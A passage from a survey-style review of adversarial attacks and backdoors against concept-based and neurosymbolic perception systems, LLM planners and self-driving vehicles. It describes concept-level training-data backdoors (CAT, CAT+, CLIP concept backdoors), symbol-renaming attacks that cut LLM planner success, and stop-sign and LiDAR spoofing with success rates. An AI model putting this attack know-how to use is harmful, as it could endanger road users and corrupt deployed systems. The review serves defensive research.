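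Sridhar's defence, SPECTRA, adds a term to the training objective that rewards large distances. The headline claim is that it raises the smallest successful change from 0.46 to over 4,200 while keeping accuracy within 2.2% of the original. The published results vary with the weight of the SPECTRA term:

| Weight of the SPECTRA term | Accuracy | Reported smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 72.2% | 0.46 |
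| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.092 | 60.2% | 236 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,250 |
| 0.300 | 54.9% | 49 million |

The two halves of the claim describe different models. The model with a figure of 4,250 lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. The model with a figure of 14.30, which Sridhar recommends for use, lost about two points.

The larger figures are also geometrically impossible. Each of the 312 concept values lies between 0 and 1, so the distance between two lists of them is at most the square root of 312, or about 17.7. Replacing one photograph's concept values with those of a photograph the model assigns to another species changes the model's answer, so the smallest successful change cannot be larger than 17.7. This argument fails only if the model gives the same answer for every photograph, and such a model would name about one bird in fifteen correctly,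 far short of 61.6%.

This means that 236, 4,250 and 49 million cannot be the smallest changes. The figure of 14.30 is possible but hard to believe, because a typical bird would then have to be at least that far from every bird the model assigns to a different species. Completely reversing about 204 of the 312 concepts would cover the same distance.

Sridhar probably calculated the distances incorrectly. The paper defines a photograph's "attackability" as one divided by its smallest change, and the reported figures match one divided by the average attackability, apart from rounding. The excess cannot come from the calculation letting altered concepts take values outside the range 0 to 1, because that extra freedom cannot make the smallest change larger.

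Two features of the method could explain it. Sridhar's version of the distance formula adds a small fixed margin to the difference in scores. If SPECTRA drives the weights of different species towards each other, the formula divides that margin by a number close to zero, and the result grows without limit even though the model is no harder to fool. A second formula in the paper requires the target species to outscore every other species by exactly the calculated margin, although an attacker only needs it to have the highest score. That formula finds a change that works but not necessarily the smallest one. Sridhar does not state which formula produced the results.

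Sridhar also calls attacks on the defended model "computationally infeasible", but a large distance does not make an attack harder to compute. The formula gives the required change in one step, whatever its size.

All these distances concern concept values, although the abstract speaks of changes to pixels. To connect the two, Sridhar uses the inequality

pixel change ≥ concept change / L,

where L is the fastest rate at which the detector's outputs can change as the pixels change. The paper gives no value for L. If L is large, the inequality guarantees almost nothing, and the erasure results of Sinha and colleagues suggest that small pixel changes can move concepts a long way. The only attacked images in the paper are two photographs of albatrosses. In both, the undefended model switches to another species and the SPECTRA model does not. Two examples show that an image attack can succeed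 against the undefended model, but they give no success rate and say little about the defence.

### Backdoors planted in the concepts

An attacker with access to the training data can train the error into the model. *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a concept-level backdoor called CAT. The attacker changes some concept labels in a small share of the training examples and labels those examples as the target class. The trained model behaves almost normally until the planted combination of concepts, the trigger, appears, and then it tends to choose the target class. A stronger version, CAT+, selects the trigger concepts more carefully.

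Lai and colleagues tested both attacks on CUB and on Animals with Attributes, a dataset covering 50 kinds of animal and 85 concepts. The trigger covered 20 of the 116 bird concepts they used from CUB and 17 of the 85 animal concepts. The table shows the share of test cases from other classes that the trigger moved to the target class.

| Altered share of training data | CUB, CAT | CUB, CAT+ | Animals, CAT | Animals, CAT+ |
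|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 24% | 78% | 31% | 25% |
| 5% | 36% | 88% | 50% | 45% |
| 10% | 59% | 93% | 65% | 65% |

CAT+ was far stronger on the birds but no better overall on the other animals. At the 2% level, ordinary accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. At 10%, it fell by about five points on the birds and eight on the other animals, enough for a developer to notice by comparison with an earlier model. Success also varied widely between target species. The default target behind these figures was among the most vulnerable, so an attacker who needed one particular wrong answer might do much worse.

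The attack was hard to spot by reading the concept lists. Three computer vision experts each looked at the lists for 30 attacked and 30 clean examples. They scored 0.67, 0.34 and 0.06 on F1, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that were correct. Someone who marked all 60 as attacked would score 0.67. GPT-4 Vision, an OpenAI model that can read images, scored between 0.61 and 0.65 in three runs.

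When testing the attack's success, however, Lai and colleagues wrote the trigger directly into the concept values after the detector had produced them. On a real system, the attacker would need an image that makes the detector output the whole combination. They call this a separate, unsolved problem and give only preliminary examples. Until someone solves it, the success rates apply to an attacker who can alter both the training data and the symbols of the running system. Such an attacker may not need a backdoor, because they can already set 20 of the 116 symbols at will.

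*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) studies backdoors in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It reports that a conventional backdoor, which relies on a visible patch, strongly alters the concepts that parts of the network respond to, while clean training leaves them stable. The paper's own attack uses no patch. Its trigger is a concept that CLIP already recognises in pictures, so a defence that searches for foreign patterns would not detect it.

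*Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes ConceptGuard, a defence against CAT built by the same team. ConceptGuard groups concepts with similar descriptions, trains a separate classifier on each group and takes a majority vote. Splitting the concepts tends to split the trigger too, so fewer classifiers learn it. With 5% of the training data altered, ConceptGuard cut CAT+'s success rate from 90% to 17% on the birds and from 64% to 9% on the other animals. It did not reduce accuracy on clean data.

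The protection depends heavily on how the groups are divided. On the animals, CAT+ succeeded 5% of the time with four groups, 9% with six and 68% with five, which was slightly more often than with no defence. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot directly tell a good split from a bad one, although with ten groups every attack succeeded less than 20% of the time.

ConceptGuard also has a certificate, a proof that the answer cannot change if the trigger is small enough. The proof assumes that each trigger concept can corrupt one classifier, so it covers at most half as many trigger concepts as there are groups. The four groups used for the birds allow at most two trigger concepts, but the tested trigger had 20. Covering all 20 would take at least 40 groups in full agreement, or about three concepts per classifier. The low success rates on the birds were therefore measured for particular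 attacks and are not guaranteed.

### From classifiers to controllers

All these experiments attack classifiers that judge each image separately. A controller receives a stream of images, and its own actions affect what the next ones show. To keep a car from braking, an attacker may have to keep "red light" false over many frames as the light grows larger and the angle changes. A success rate for single images does not show how long the error would last.

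The published rates also average over many concepts that differ greatly in importance. The 66% erasure rate on the birds, for example, covers everything from wing colour to beak size. Only a few predicates can change the outcome of a driving rule at any moment, and any one of them may be much easier or much harder to erase than the average concept.

The distinction between the two aims is less clear when a controller has memory. Sinha and colleagues require an attack to leave the final answer for the picture unchanged, so it does not harm the decision at that moment. In a controller with a reward machine, a false symbol can leave the next action unchanged but still enter the memory, where it affects later actions. To measure that danger, an experiment would have to attack the images, use a trained detector to produce the labels, and count completed tasks. Nodari counted completed tasks without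 using a detector, and the studies of bottleneck models used detectors but did not include tasks that unfold over time.

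## Does adding rules make a system harder to fool?

Attackers can falsify individual concepts, but rules might limit the damage, because a false symbol often contradicts other symbols that are still true.

Each condition added to a system leaves an attacker with fewer combinations of attributes that will fool it. For example, a system might accept an object as a stop sign only if it is red, has eight sides and carries the word "STOP". To pass off a speed-limit sign as a stop sign, an attacker has to make the detector misread every attribute that differs. If the detector gets only the colour wrong, the combination matches no sign and the system can reject it.

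But the rule requires all its conditions to hold, so one false attribute is enough to hide a real stop sign. The benefit depends on what the attacker wants and how the system handles a contradiction. It could raise an alarm, choose the closest match (as Chen and Zhao's sign classifier does), or ignore the sign, which would suit an attacker who wants the car to drive on.

False detections are harder to catch when they are consistent with each other. If the detector reports red, eight sides and "STOP" where there is no sign, the rule is satisfied and the car brakes. Sinha and colleagues showed that the named concepts also give an attacker clear targets.

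Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose using a rule of this kind as a test. They would search for a small change to a picture that makes a network break the rule "red and octagonal means stop sign", rather than one that produces a wrong class. They expect this search to be narrower because the picture must also meet the conditions on the concepts. A fuller paper with the same main title, *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026), reports that adding concepts can narrow the search further and that retraining on the examples the search finds improves robustness. But a change that hides both "red" and "stop sign" does not break the rule, so this test would not count it as a failure.

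### How a true rule can spread an error

Teso (2020) warned early on, in *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?*, that a correct rule can make an attack worse. In the paper's example, a network reads two handwritten digits between 1 and 4, and a rule requires them to add up to 5. The true digits are 1 and 4. The network gives the first picture a 0.9 probability of being a 1 and a 0.1 probability of being a 2. The second picture is so unclear that all four values get about 0.25, with 4 slightly ahead. The system answers "1 and 4" with or without the rule, but the rule raises its confidence from about 0.23 to 0.9.

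Now suppose a perturbation of the first picture swaps its two probabilities, so that 2 gets 0.9. Without the rule, the system answers "2 and 4", which gets one digit wrong. With the rule, it answers with the most probable pair that adds up to 5, which is "2 and 3". Both digits are now wrong, although the attacker never touched the second picture, and the system's confidence is still about 0.9.

Teso set these probabilities by hand, and the outcome depends on the second picture being unclear. If the network had given the second digit a probability of 0.97 for 4 and 0.01 for each other value, "1 and 4" would score 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.097, against 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for "2 and 3", and the rule would have corrected the attacked digit. In this example, the rule corrects the attacked digit only if the network favours 4 over 3 in the second picture by more than nine to one, the ratio by which it favours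 2 over 1 in the first.

The rule makes the two readings agree, and the system keeps the more confident one whether or not it is correct. Teso concludes that engineers have to make the whole system robust, not just one network. Knowing the rules might also help an attacker find the smallest change that produces a chosen error.

### Detectors that check one another

Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, built a defence on the same principle. Their system, KEMLP, surrounds a main sign classifier with weaker detectors and connects them through two kinds of rule. Some detectors look for evidence that is necessary for a sign, such as the octagon of a stop sign. Others look for evidence that is sufficient, which could be the word "STOP". Rearranged slightly, the formula for combining them is

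score = b + w₀m + Σ wᵢsᵢ − Σ wⱼ(1 − sⱼ),

where a positive score means "stop sign". The main classifier contributes m, which is +1 for a stop sign and −1 otherwise. Each sᵢ is 1 if a detector finds sufficient evidence, each sⱼ is 1 if a detector finds necessary evidence, and the weights w come from training. The constant b sets the starting point. An octagon adds nothing to the score, since other objects may have eight sides, but a missing octagon lowers it.

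An example with invented weights shows how requiring an octagon can both help and hurt. Suppose b is 0, the main classifier's weight is 2 and the octagon's weight is 3. If the main classifier mistakes a speed-limit sign for a stop sign, the score is 2 − 3 = −1, and the system rejects the mistake. If an attacker hides the octagon of a real stop sign, the score is again −1, and the system misses a sign that its main classifier recognised correctly. Adding a detector that reads "STOP", also with a weight of 2, would raise the score to 1 and recover the sign, so extra evidence can correct errors that a necessary condition introduces.

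Gürel and colleagues prove that, under conditions they call mild, the combination is more accurate than the main classifier alone, averaged over clean and attacked pictures. Each extra detector can be fairly weak. But the proof assumes that, for any given sign, the detectors make independent errors, even on attacked pictures. The detectors all examine the same picture, so one change could mislead several at once. Gürel and colleagues suggest building the octagon detector with traditional image processing instead of a neural network, which should make shared errors less likely.

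In road-sign experiments, KEMLP was more robust than adversarial training and other defences, and its accuracy on clean pictures was similar or higher. The tests included physical attacks, limited pixel changes, unfamiliar attacks and natural corruptions.

### The same network with and without a program

KEMLP added detectors as well as rules, so its results do not isolate the effect of the rules. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) compares two more closely matched systems. Both use the same type of network for perception, but one produces the answer with more neural layers and the other with a logic program. The program is written in Scallop, a language that lets a network learn through the program's calculations. The attacker knew the whole system, including the program.

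The next table gives accuracy on normal inputs and the share of that accuracy lost to the attack. The program versions used the three most probable explanations for each answer. Attack strength differed between tasks, so results can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Accuracy, neural | Accuracy, with program | Lost to attack, neural | Lost to attack, with program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add three digits | 98% | 98% | 18% | 7% |
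| Add five digits | 28% | 96% | 99% | 10% |
| Count the 3s and 4s among five digits | 98% | 98% | 31% | 9% |
| Recognise everyday objects | 77% | 71% | 97% | 94% |
| Identify leaves | 86% | 82% | 60% | 71% |
| Recognise spoken words | 86% | 85% | 66% | 87% |
| Trace a path between dots | 73% | 73% | 71% | 99% |

The program clearly helped with arithmetic. The five-digit sum exaggerates the benefit, because the neural model had barely learned the task. The counting task is a fairer test, since both versions were about 98% accurate before the attack. A plain network has to learn to count as well as to recognise digits, and an attacker can exploit errors in either skill. With a program, the counting is always correct, so an attacker can exploit only errors in digit recognition.

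The advantage did not extend to the other tasks. On everyday objects, both versions lost nearly all their accuracy. The program for that task used background facts such as "has wheels", which a picture may not show. On leaves, the program used visible features such as shape and texture, but the neural version still withstood the attack better. The neural version also did better on spoken words, where the program worked from speech sounds. However, the two speech models had different training objectives, so the rules may not account for the whole difference.

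On the path task, the network learned a reasoning shortcut. It was supposed to identify where the dots were and which points a line connected. Richards and colleagues plotted its symbols and found that it instead encoded its answer by switching a single dot on and off, whatever the picture showed. Its normal accuracy matched the neural model's, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

The attack removed 97% of one shortcut model's accuracy and 99% of another's, compared with 71% of the neural model's. This fits the idea of a pivotal predicate, since an attacker needs to change only one dot if the decision depends on it. But the evidence comes from a single task, and shortcuts may not fully explain the vulnerability. Richards and colleagues describe no shortcuts in the leaf or speech models, which were also more vulnerable than their neural counterparts.

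### Rules as a training signal

Rules can also shape a detector during training without deciding anything afterwards. Shafiee Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi (2026), in *NeuroShield*, trained a network to recognise 43 German traffic signs and attributes such as shape, colour and icon. Separate outputs predict the class and the attributes, so the network doesn't calculate the class from the attributes. During training, it incurs a penalty when it is confident of a class but not of the attributes that belong to it:

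penalty = −log min(1, Π pⱼ^wⱼ / p_class).

Here p_class is the probability of the class, and the product combines the probabilities of its attributes, each with a weight. Suppose the class "stop sign" has one attribute, "octagon", with a weight of 1. If "stop sign" has a probability of 0.9 and "octagon" has 0.3, the ratio is one third and the penalty is about 1.1. If both had a probability of 0.9, there would be no penalty.

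The results compare an attack that alters the picture in one step with a stronger one that refines the change over many steps. Both keep the change to each pixel within the same limit.

| Training | Unaltered signs correct | Correct under one-step attack | Correct under many-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 36.7% | 25.5% |
| With rules only | 97.9% | 38.3% | 19.9% |
| On one-step attacks | 96.5% | 45.0% | 35.0% |
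| On one-step attacks, with rules | 98.2% | 63.1% | 42.7% |
| On many-step attacks | 4.5% | 43.6% | 38.7% |
| On many-step attacks, with rules | 98.5% | 65.8% | 56.0% |

Against the stronger attack, the network trained with the rules but without adversarial training did slightly worse than the one trained ordinarily. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues acknowledge that logic alone is not enough. Combining the rules with adversarial training produced the best results in the table.

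The size of that benefit is uncertain. The headline gain against the many-step attack is 17.35 percentage points, from 38.65% to 56%, but the network that scored 38.65% recognised only 4.5% of unaltered signs. Its much higher accuracy under attack suggests a failure in training or measurement. The networks trained on one-step attacks all worked normally, so they offer a better comparison. Among them, the rules added about 8 points against the many-step attack and 18 against the one-step attack. Those gains are useful, but the published scores cover only the class of the sign and not whether its attributes stayed correct, which would matter to a controller that acts on them.

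### Which false answers the rules allow

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of what rules can block. It compares plain networks with DeepProbLog, which passes a network's outputs to a probabilistic logic program. Both versions had the same image encoder, training data and training procedure. The attacker altered 10% of the training pictures and their final labels so that a trigger would later produce a chosen answer, but could not change the rules.

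There were four tasks:

- **Addition and multiplication** combine a digit read from a picture with a second digit that the system receives directly.
- **Clothing** requires the system to recognise an item that suits the season of a second, known item and belongs on a different part of the body.
- **Driving** uses 21 yes-or-no concepts from a street scene to choose among the actions forward, stop, left and right.

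In the first three tasks, the attacker controls the picture but not the second input. Corallo and colleagues define the reachability of a target answer t as

R(t) = max over z of P(the rules give t from z and the other input).

This is the largest share of cases in which one fixed false symbol z leads to the target. Suppose the attacker wants every sum to come out as 9. If the trigger makes the network read a 5, the answer is 9 only when the other digit is 4, or about one time in ten. No other false digit does better. In multiplication, reading a 0 always gives 0, so a target of 0 is fully reachable. A product of 13 is unreachable because no two single digits multiply to 13.

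The table compares these limits with the success of BadNets, the oldest of the four backdoor attacks in the study.

| Task and target | Highest success the rules allow | Success against plain network | Success with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, "9" | 10.5% | 99.8% | 9.8% |
| Multiplication, "0" | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Multiplication, "13" | 0% | 59.9% | 0% |
| Clothing, "bag" | 81.2% | 99.9% | 81.6% |
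| Clothing, "ankle boot" | 56.6% | 99.9% | 56.7% |
| Driving, "forward" | 100% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| Driving, "stop" | 100% | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| Driving, "forward and stop" | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |

The measured rates are within three percentage points of the predicted limits, which depend on the rules and the mix of inputs rather than on the attack. These limits assume that the trigger always produces the same false symbol. An attacker who knows the rules can make roughly the same calculation and choose an easy target.

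The driving results are the most relevant to controllers. All 21 concepts come from the picture, so there is no independent input to check them against. The rules blocked only the contradictory command "forward and stop". "Forward" alone is a legitimate action, and the one an attacker would want at a red light. Averaged over the four attacks, the backdoor for "forward" succeeded in 85% of cases with rules and 82% without.

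Rules also offered little protection when the attacker would accept any wrong answer. If the picture shows a 5 and the other digit is 8, misreading the 5 as a 7 gives 15, which is wrong but still obeys the rules of addition. In this version of the addition task, BadNets succeeded 98% of the time against the plain network and 93% with rules. Another attack succeeded more often with rules (86%) than without them (56%). Multiplication was an exception, with rules reducing the success of one attack from 83% to less than 1%. Corallo and colleagues attribute this to the large number of possible answers, which makes it harder for the network to learn a false pattern that still obeys the rules.

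The rules did not prevent the network from learning the trigger. When the attacker altered only 1% of the training data, triggered pictures already formed a separate group in the network's internal representation, sooner than in the plain network. The protection came at a later stage, where the program could not turn the corrupted reading into the attacker's answer. Corallo and colleagues warn that an attacker who also altered concept labels, as Lai and colleagues did in their backdoor attacks, might get past this protection.

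### Why studies of concept bottlenecks disagree

A concept bottleneck has named symbols but usually no handwritten rules, because its final stage learns how to weigh the concepts. It therefore helps to separate the effect of naming symbols from the effect of constraining them. Earlier findings seemed to conflict. Rasheed and colleagues reported in 2024 that bottleneck models could classify more pictures correctly than ordinary networks under weak and moderate attacks, but Sinha and colleagues found that the models' concepts were easy to falsify.

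Zhang and colleagues point out that these studies measured different things. Rasheed and colleagues checked the final class, while Sinha and colleagues checked the concepts, using attacks designed to leave the class unchanged. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Zhang and colleagues also compared kinds of change. They used an image generator that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture by way of a layer of named concepts. They could alter the picture gradually by nudging the latent code, or switch a concept, such as a wing colour, before the generator produced the picture. An ordinary classifier and a bottleneck model with the same underlying network then classified the result. The test used only pictures on which the two models initially agreed.

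The models had different weaknesses when an optimised attack searched for the most damaging change. The table gives the share of bird pictures that kept their original classification.

| What the attack changed | Ordinary classifier | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| Latent code, smaller change | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent code, larger change | 8% | 23.5% |
| Concepts, smaller change | 72% | 60.5% |
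| Concepts, larger change | 44% | 41% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck helps against latent changes by filtering out some irrelevant variation, but does worse against concept changes because it lets them affect the answer more directly. The evidence in the last row is weaker. If this test used 200 pictures, like the study's other tests, the three-point difference is only six pictures.

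With random changes, by contrast, the bottleneck model changed its answer on birds more often than the ordinary classifier at all nine tested strengths, five for the latent code and four for concepts. After a small latent change, it predicted a different species in 31.4% of cases, compared with 27.1% for the ordinary classifier. With five concepts switched, the figures were 80.1% and 77.7%.

Only the difference at five switched concepts remained statistically significant after correction for nine comparisons. Even that result is less certain than it looks, because the five groups of pictures behind each comparison could overlap. The bottleneck's advantage against latent changes therefore applies to optimised attacks and does not mean that it is more stable in general.

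These figures also don't measure false symbols the way Nodari's experiments did. Switching a concept in the generator changes the picture itself. If a bird's wing and beak really look different, another species may be the correct answer, so some of the changed predictions may not be errors.

The number of switched concepts also did not reliably predict how often the answer changed. How far the bottleneck model's own concept readings moved was a better predictor. This would make sense if some concepts hardly affect the decision while others are pivotal.

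Stability also depended on the task. On ten classes of everyday objects, both models were almost completely stable under latent changes, and switching ten concepts changed only about 6% of answers. After Zhang and colleagues added ten similar classes, a moderate latent change altered 6.1% of the bottleneck model's answers and 8.0% of the ordinary classifier's. With a different underlying network, it altered 10.0% of the bottleneck model's answers and 6.7% of the ordinary classifier's, so similar classes do not guarantee an advantage for the bottleneck model.

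Adding concepts brought no steady improvement either. With 27 concepts available and ten switched, the bottleneck model changed its answer slightly less often than the ordinary classifier, but with 36 concepts it did so slightly more often. Extra concepts can provide redundant evidence, but they can also be unreliable or so closely related that they fail together. All these results come from generated pictures and bottlenecks added to already trained networks, so other designs may behave differently.

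### Planners that depend on names

Language models can also plan from symbols, but they may rely on what the names suggest instead of the rules that connect the symbols. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, gave the actions, predicates and objects in planning tasks misleading new names while keeping the logic the same. They report drops in success of over 70%, though the effect varied widely. The success rate of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, fell from 83% to 14% on a door-unlocking task, but only from 100% to 92% on a simpler task with feedback after each action. When asked to translate the names back into ordinary language, the model recovered most of their meanings and then planned well. A symbolic solver finds the same plan whatever the names are, so this weakness does not affect a controller whose rules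 run as a program. Newer language models may also cope better than those in the study.

### When rules help

The driving rule "red light or car in front means brake" cannot expose a false symbol, because it allows every combination of "red light" and "car in front". To detect false symbols, engineers need to add rules that exclude some combinations.

The rules also need evidence that the attack leaves unchanged, such as the second digit in the arithmetic tasks, and this evidence helps only if it conflicts with the particular falsehood the attacker needs. A map might provide such evidence for a car. If the map records a traffic light at a junction and the detector finds none, the car can respond to the contradiction by slowing down. But if the detector reports green when the light is red, its report still agrees with the map.

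That evidence must outweigh the false symbol, or the system may "correct" the true symbol to match the false one, as in Teso's example. Each symbol must also represent what it is named after, since a rule about dots is useless when the network uses the dot symbol to encode its answer. If the rules only guide training, the NeuroShield results suggest combining them with adversarial training.

Even if a rule exposes every contradiction, the controller must still choose how to respond. If a car's controller brakes whenever the evidence conflicts, an attacker will find it harder to send the car through a red light but easier to stop it on an open road, because one false symbol is enough to create a contradiction.

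## What has been shown against the perception of real vehicles?

A false concept in a bird classifier is harmless, but a similar error in a self-driving car could cause a crash. After detection, the car's software usually tracks each object from frame to frame, combines data from several sensors, predicts how other road users will move and plans a response. Fooling the detector changes the car's behaviour only if the error persists through these steps.

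Most experiments test only the detector. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, and notes that earlier surveys rarely assessed whether such attacks change what the vehicle does. Khan and colleagues surveyed 48 studies and found that most attack a single sensor, with little testing in the real world or over long periods. Two-thirds of the 237 papers in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a survey by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri of work up to May 2025, concern computer vision in general rather than autonomous systems.

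### A stop sign that disappears

Stop signs are the most common target. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether published attacks on stop-sign detectors would make a car run the sign. The researchers filmed altered signs outdoors and measured how often four public detectors missed them at different distances. They then dropped the sign from the detector's output at the same rates in a driving simulator, where a tracker, a planner from Apollo (Baidu's driving software) and ordinary controllers drove the car.

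Averaged over distance, the detectors missed the altered signs 5% to 71% of the time, depending on the attack and the detector. But at every speed where the car reliably stopped for an unaltered sign, it also stopped for the altered sign in every run.

The 71% figure overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over distances of up to 45 metres, but the detector could not recognise even an unaltered stop sign beyond 20 metres. An unaltered sign has a miss rate of 66% by the same calculation, so the attack added only about five percentage points.

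The tracker explains most of the remaining gap. A typical tracker adds an object to its list after a few consecutive detections and removes it only after a set number of consecutive misses. Suppose a detector misses a sign in 60% of frames and each miss is independent of the others. The chance that it misses the sign in all of the next six frames is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. For 40 frames, the chance is roughly one in a billion. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested trackers with removal limits of 6 and 40 misses.

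The distance at which the misses occur matters more than their average rate. At 30 miles per hour, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. Under one attack, the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker was tracking the sign in time for the car to brake.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to take the whole vehicle into account. The average miss rates rose by 17 to 21 percentage points, but the share of runs in which the car ran the sign rose from zero to about 70%. One redesigned attack had an average miss rate of 70%, almost the same as the highest among the original attacks. It made the car run the sign in 40% of runs at 25 miles per hour and in all runs at 30. The two attacks targeted different detectors, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that an average miss rate is a poor predictor of the car's behaviour.

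When the researchers varied the tracker and the braking, one of the original attacks made the car run the sign in 18% of runs on average, and only when the car braked gently. The simulator dropped detections at random within each range of distances. On a real road, the detector may miss the sign for more frames in a row, because the angle and the light change gradually. A tracker would then lose the sign more often than in these tests.

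### Signs that commercial cars remember

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, drove four recent commercial car models past altered stop signs and speed-limit signs. They took the attacks from three earlier papers and developed each one on two public detectors, without access to the cars' own software. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. They ran each combination three times.

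The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. It worked every time in the other two, both involving the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for attacks on unfamiliar detectors.

An attack counted as successful if the car failed to show the driver a sign it should have shown. The tests therefore show what the sign-recognition system reported, but not whether any car would have braked. The researchers estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous, because it counts every car from the five brands that might have been involved, although the researchers tested only one model from each of four brands.

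After detecting a sign for one second, three of the four cars still had it in memory a minute later, and they cleared it only after driving past the place where it had stood. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds.

This memory makes it harder to hide a sign but easier to create a false one. To hide a sign, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could register it. To create a false sign, it has to succeed only once. If there are m such moments as the car approaches, and the attack succeeds at each with probability x, then

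chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

An attack that succeeds 50% of the time at each of five moments has a 3% chance of hiding a sign and a 97% chance of creating a false one. In Nodari's experiments, invented labels also did more damage than suppressed ones, partly because the reward machine stored them.

Wang, Xie and colleagues used a version of these formulas to re-evaluate published attacks. They measured the attacks' success against detectors outdoors, then estimated their success against a car with sign memory. Three hiding attacks designed with knowledge of the detector had average success rates per frame of 57%, 87% and 48%. With memory, the estimated success rates fell to 7%, 45% and 5%. The next table compares hiding signs with creating false ones for the one method they evaluated both ways.

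| Aim | Estimated success, known detector | Estimated success, unfamiliar detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a real stop sign | 45% | 12% |
| Create a false stop sign | 88% | 64% |

They suggest that memory may be a major reason why the attacks failed against commercial cars, but their road tests offer little support for this. The one car without it recognised the stop sign under all six versions of the attacks, and the only two successes were against a car that had it. The attacks may instead have failed to transfer from public detectors to the manufacturers' own, which nobody outside the companies can examine.

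The low test speed also favoured the cars. At 5 miles per hour, they took about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, so they had many more chances to register a sign than at normal speed. The attacks' low success rate could therefore understate the risk on a real road.

In other studies, a detector still detects a sign but misclassifies it. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe one in which a classifier labeled a 30 km/h limit as 80. This result is for a classifier alone, and a car that also uses a map or a stored record of the previous limit might respond differently.

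### An obstacle that goes unseen

Attacks that hide pedestrians affected the vehicle's driving much more than attacks on stop signs did. In the simulator that Wang, Luo and colleagues used, an existing, unmodified attack made the car hit a pedestrian in 47% of runs. Averaged over three detectors, the collision rate was 7% at 25 miles per hour, 53% at 30 and 80% at 35. Redesigning the attack raised the overall rate to 82%.

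The increase in collisions with speed is consistent with longer braking distances, since a faster car has to detect the pedestrian earlier. But the published results do not include collision rates for pedestrians without the attack, so some of the collisions at higher speeds may have happened because the detectors would have recognised people too late even without it.

The strongest evidence from physical vehicles concerns LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tried to hide a pedestrian from a car travelling at up to 60 km/h. The attacker was at the roadside and had no access to the car, and the pedestrian stood next to the lane for safety.

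At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian in at least 96% of frames until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance at that speed. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian in every frame between 20 and 30 metres, so the attack caused the misses there. Misses this persistent are much harder for a tracker to compensate for than the scattered ones in the stop-sign tests.

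Sato and colleagues also tested a newer sensor that tries to recognise its own laser pulses. At 60 km/h, their attack succeeded in every frame beyond 40 metres but in only 50% of frames between 20 and 30 metres. Without interference, the detector found the pedestrian in just 49% of frames at that closer range, so if success means that the detector missed the pedestrian, the attack made no measurable difference there.

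No self-driving software controlled the car in either of these tests, so a person could have been driving. In a separate test, Autoware drove a small vehicle. The vehicle normally stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car, but under attack it failed to detect the car and drove into it. The driving mode on its display changed from "Follow", which requires it to stop behind an object ahead, to "Forward".

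This is the real-world equivalent of making "car in front" false in the driving rule. The vehicle's program behaved as it should on an empty road. But the vehicle was moving at only 5 km/h, and Sato and colleagues report the crash as a demonstration, without a success rate. They think the attack would very likely also work on a self-driving car at higher speeds. That is a reasonable inference from the two tests, but neither showed it directly.

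### When a second sensor disagrees

The Autoware vehicle relied on LiDAR to detect objects. A camera might have contradicted the false report, which is why most self-driving cars combine several types of sensor. Khan and colleagues distinguish two main ways to combine sensor data. Early fusion merges the raw data before detecting objects. Late fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor and then matches the results, for instance when a camera and a LiDAR both detect an object in nearly the same place.

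Late fusion needs a rule for when sensors disagree. An "and" rule, which requires both sensors to report an obstacle, makes false obstacles harder to create but real ones easier to hide. An "or" rule, which accepts a report from either sensor, does the opposite. Many systems weigh the reports instead. In the analysis by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, an error gets through fusion only when the attacked sensor dominates the combined result.

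Fusion also gives attackers another target. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack that kept false LiDAR data consistent with the camera data. Its designers tested it on eight perception models, five of which combined the two sensors. Khan and colleagues demonstrate a different attack on fusion, but only in a digital simulation. They found few studies of fusion, so the evidence does not show how much fusion protects a typical commercial car. Sato and colleagues expect fusion to help but consider it far from sufficient as a defence.

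### Emergency lights

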